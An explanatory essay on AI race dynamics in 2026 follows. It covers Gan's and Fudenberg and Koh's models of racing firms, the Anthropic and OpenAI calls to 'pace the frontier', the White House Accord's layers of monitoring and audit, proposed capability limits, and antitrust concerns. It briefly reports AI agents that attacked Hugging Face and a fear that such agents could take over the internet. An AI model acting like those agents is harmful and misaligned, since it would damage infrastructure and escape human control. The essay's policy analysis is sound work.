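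One firm's restraint achieves little. If a single firm adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three firms. Most of it comes from the restrained firm's own research, since the risk would have been about 61% if its rivals had not reacted. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

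Complete and immediate publication of capability research would slow the race as much as the common rule does. All three firms would work from the same discoveries, so none could get ahead. Extra research by any firm would bring forward every firm's arrival equally and raise the danger for all in the same proportion, so a firm deciding how much to do would weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this. Companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would read the results. The model also covers only misaligned AI, so it leaves out criminals who might use published methods.

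None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that companies race this hard. Gan also assumes that delay is useful, with each year of safety research cutting the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Without that assumption, even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

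If the assumed risk is 25%, which is closer to some published forecasts, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%. But the contest then accounts for only 44% of the gap on average, so the benefit of a common rule is more certain than the large role of the prize.

The two models reach different conclusions about voluntary restraint mainly because they differ on what rivals can do after a firm breaks its promise. In Gan's model, rivals cannot respond, so a firm gains by cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can start racing at once, and fear of this can lead both firms to keep their promises. Real developers respond to each other, often within weeks, but only to what they can see, and they keep their strongest AI systems hidden.

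### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should decide the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing it. OpenAI had argued in a report a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules.

The next month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down, and explained that each company was under intense pressure not to do so alone. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman also said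 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By September, researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest case for slowing down on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more destructive if they had been more capable. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

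- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuous access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Companies would not have to halt training. He dismissed the 2023 proposals for a pause because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model suggests that a delay of this length would help but leave much of the danger. The risk falls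 only from 75% to 47% when the common rule may add at most 12 months.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support too.

The promises behind this agreement were narrower than the language suggested. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, and slowing down depended on an agreement with others. An article in Lawfare quotes a similar promise from a leading developer, which expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors did the same and others could verify it.

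Conditional promises like this can support restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, but only once one company starts. If two companies each wait for the other to slow down first, both will keep racing. The evaluators could help by shortening the time a company can race in secret. They would then have to report how fast the company is progressing, which is the information it most wants to keep from its rivals.

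In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five main elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Such a law would amount to the common rule in Gan's model, at least for American companies, and pacing would no longer be voluntary.

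Amodei still believed that competition could spread good practices. The sequel describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Those companies then usually became much more interested in the practices. This may help explain why promises of outside evaluation spread so quickly. Competition for recruits is less likely to spread slower development, since a company that slows down alone can lose its customers and its lead, which new recruits cannot easily make up for.

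Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so was encouraging others to join both races. If a company can also set an example from second place, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing its influence on safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

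1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The document contains no penalties and leaves open whether its terms should later become law. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

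The Accord contains nothing about how fast the companies may develop AI. About a week earlier, Trump had ruled out slowing development, writing that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mills reported. Amodei signed but called the document only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan applied the takeoff model to the Accord and concluded that the agreement would not slow the race, because each firm would gain as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger by pushing firms to do more safety research, but firms in the model respond to better safety by racing harder. When each has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, it also raises its research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, so a good auditor might achieve more.

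On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented new products for more independent AI agents, but Altman said that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could relieve some pressure from investors, although Basu reported that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

### A limit on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman addressed speed more directly by proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability may advance only as fast as safety does.

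Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and does not depend on a particular set of exam questions.

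Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. So a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous agent.

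Limiting computing power instead would have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, so a company could keep advancing without using more chips. These objections do not rule out a limit, but they suggest that it would have to combine several measures and that the companies would have to revise it often.

### Had anyone slowed down?

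As of early December 2026, no company is known to have slowed down as part of a joint plan. Several have delayed or paused work on particular models, but they did so alone or because the government wanted it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November.

Outside evaluation had advanced furthest. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, though these did not give the assessors the full access OpenAI had promised. The Accord's companies had promised audits but did not have to publish the results. The limits on capability were still a proposal, and the two companies disagreed about how to measure capability.

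A slowdown would be hard to recognise from outside. A company that releases models less often might be progressing just as fast internally, and one that keeps releasing them might be progressing more slowly than it would without its new safety rules. Evaluators could settle this by comparing each company's planned and actual research spending, its computing power and the capabilities of its internal models over several months, but none has published such a comparison.

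Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the two companies a rare moment but noted that they still faced pressures to move fast. The most obvious is financial, since both need steadily better models to justify their valuations.

### The antitrust problem

Even companies that want to slow down together may fear that doing so is illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on holding back their products, because customers then pay more for less. A joint pause could look like exactly this. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already identified the problem. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

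- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and all agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

The two versions that rely on agreements between companies come closest to what Altman and Amodei now want, but also carry the clearest antitrust risk. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety, whether or not their fears are justified, and recommends clearer legal protection for such cooperation.

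An antitrust exemption could provide that protection, but it would have to be narrow. American guidance already allows judges to weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning it outright. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet to discuss release dates for their next models could easily end up discussing prices too. Crowell & Moring, a law firm Gan cites, says that even the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

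An exemption would also only permit an agreement, without enforcing it. In Gan's model, the firms would still break the agreement because they would still gain from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, permission might be enough if the companies could monitor one another.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics of these plans suspect the companies' motives. The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leader has the most to lose if a rival overtakes it, so it may welcome rules that slow everyone down. A rich company could also afford required tests and audits more easily than a new one.

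In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argued that Amodei, as the head of that company, should not decide how the race slows down, even if his concern was sincere.

One reply is that rules can exempt small companies. Another Lawfare article cites legislation that applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this protects them from higher costs, and the article recommends examining AI companies' experience as well as a bill's text. For instance, a start-up that builds on a large developer's model may pay indirectly for that developer's compliance.

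Whether a slowdown favours the leaders also depends on what it limits. A cap on the most advanced capability would hurt them most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace themselves, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader eventually slows down or pauses and gives up its lead. If every company had to cut its research by the same proportion, the leader could stay ahead for longer. An expensive licence would favour the leader most, since it might keep some rivals out of the race.

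Protecting established companies could make AI safer while leaving customers worse off. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing firms, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan leaves out prices and the benefits of AI to its users, so the model cannot show whether the lower risk from having fewer competitors would outweigh the harm to customers.
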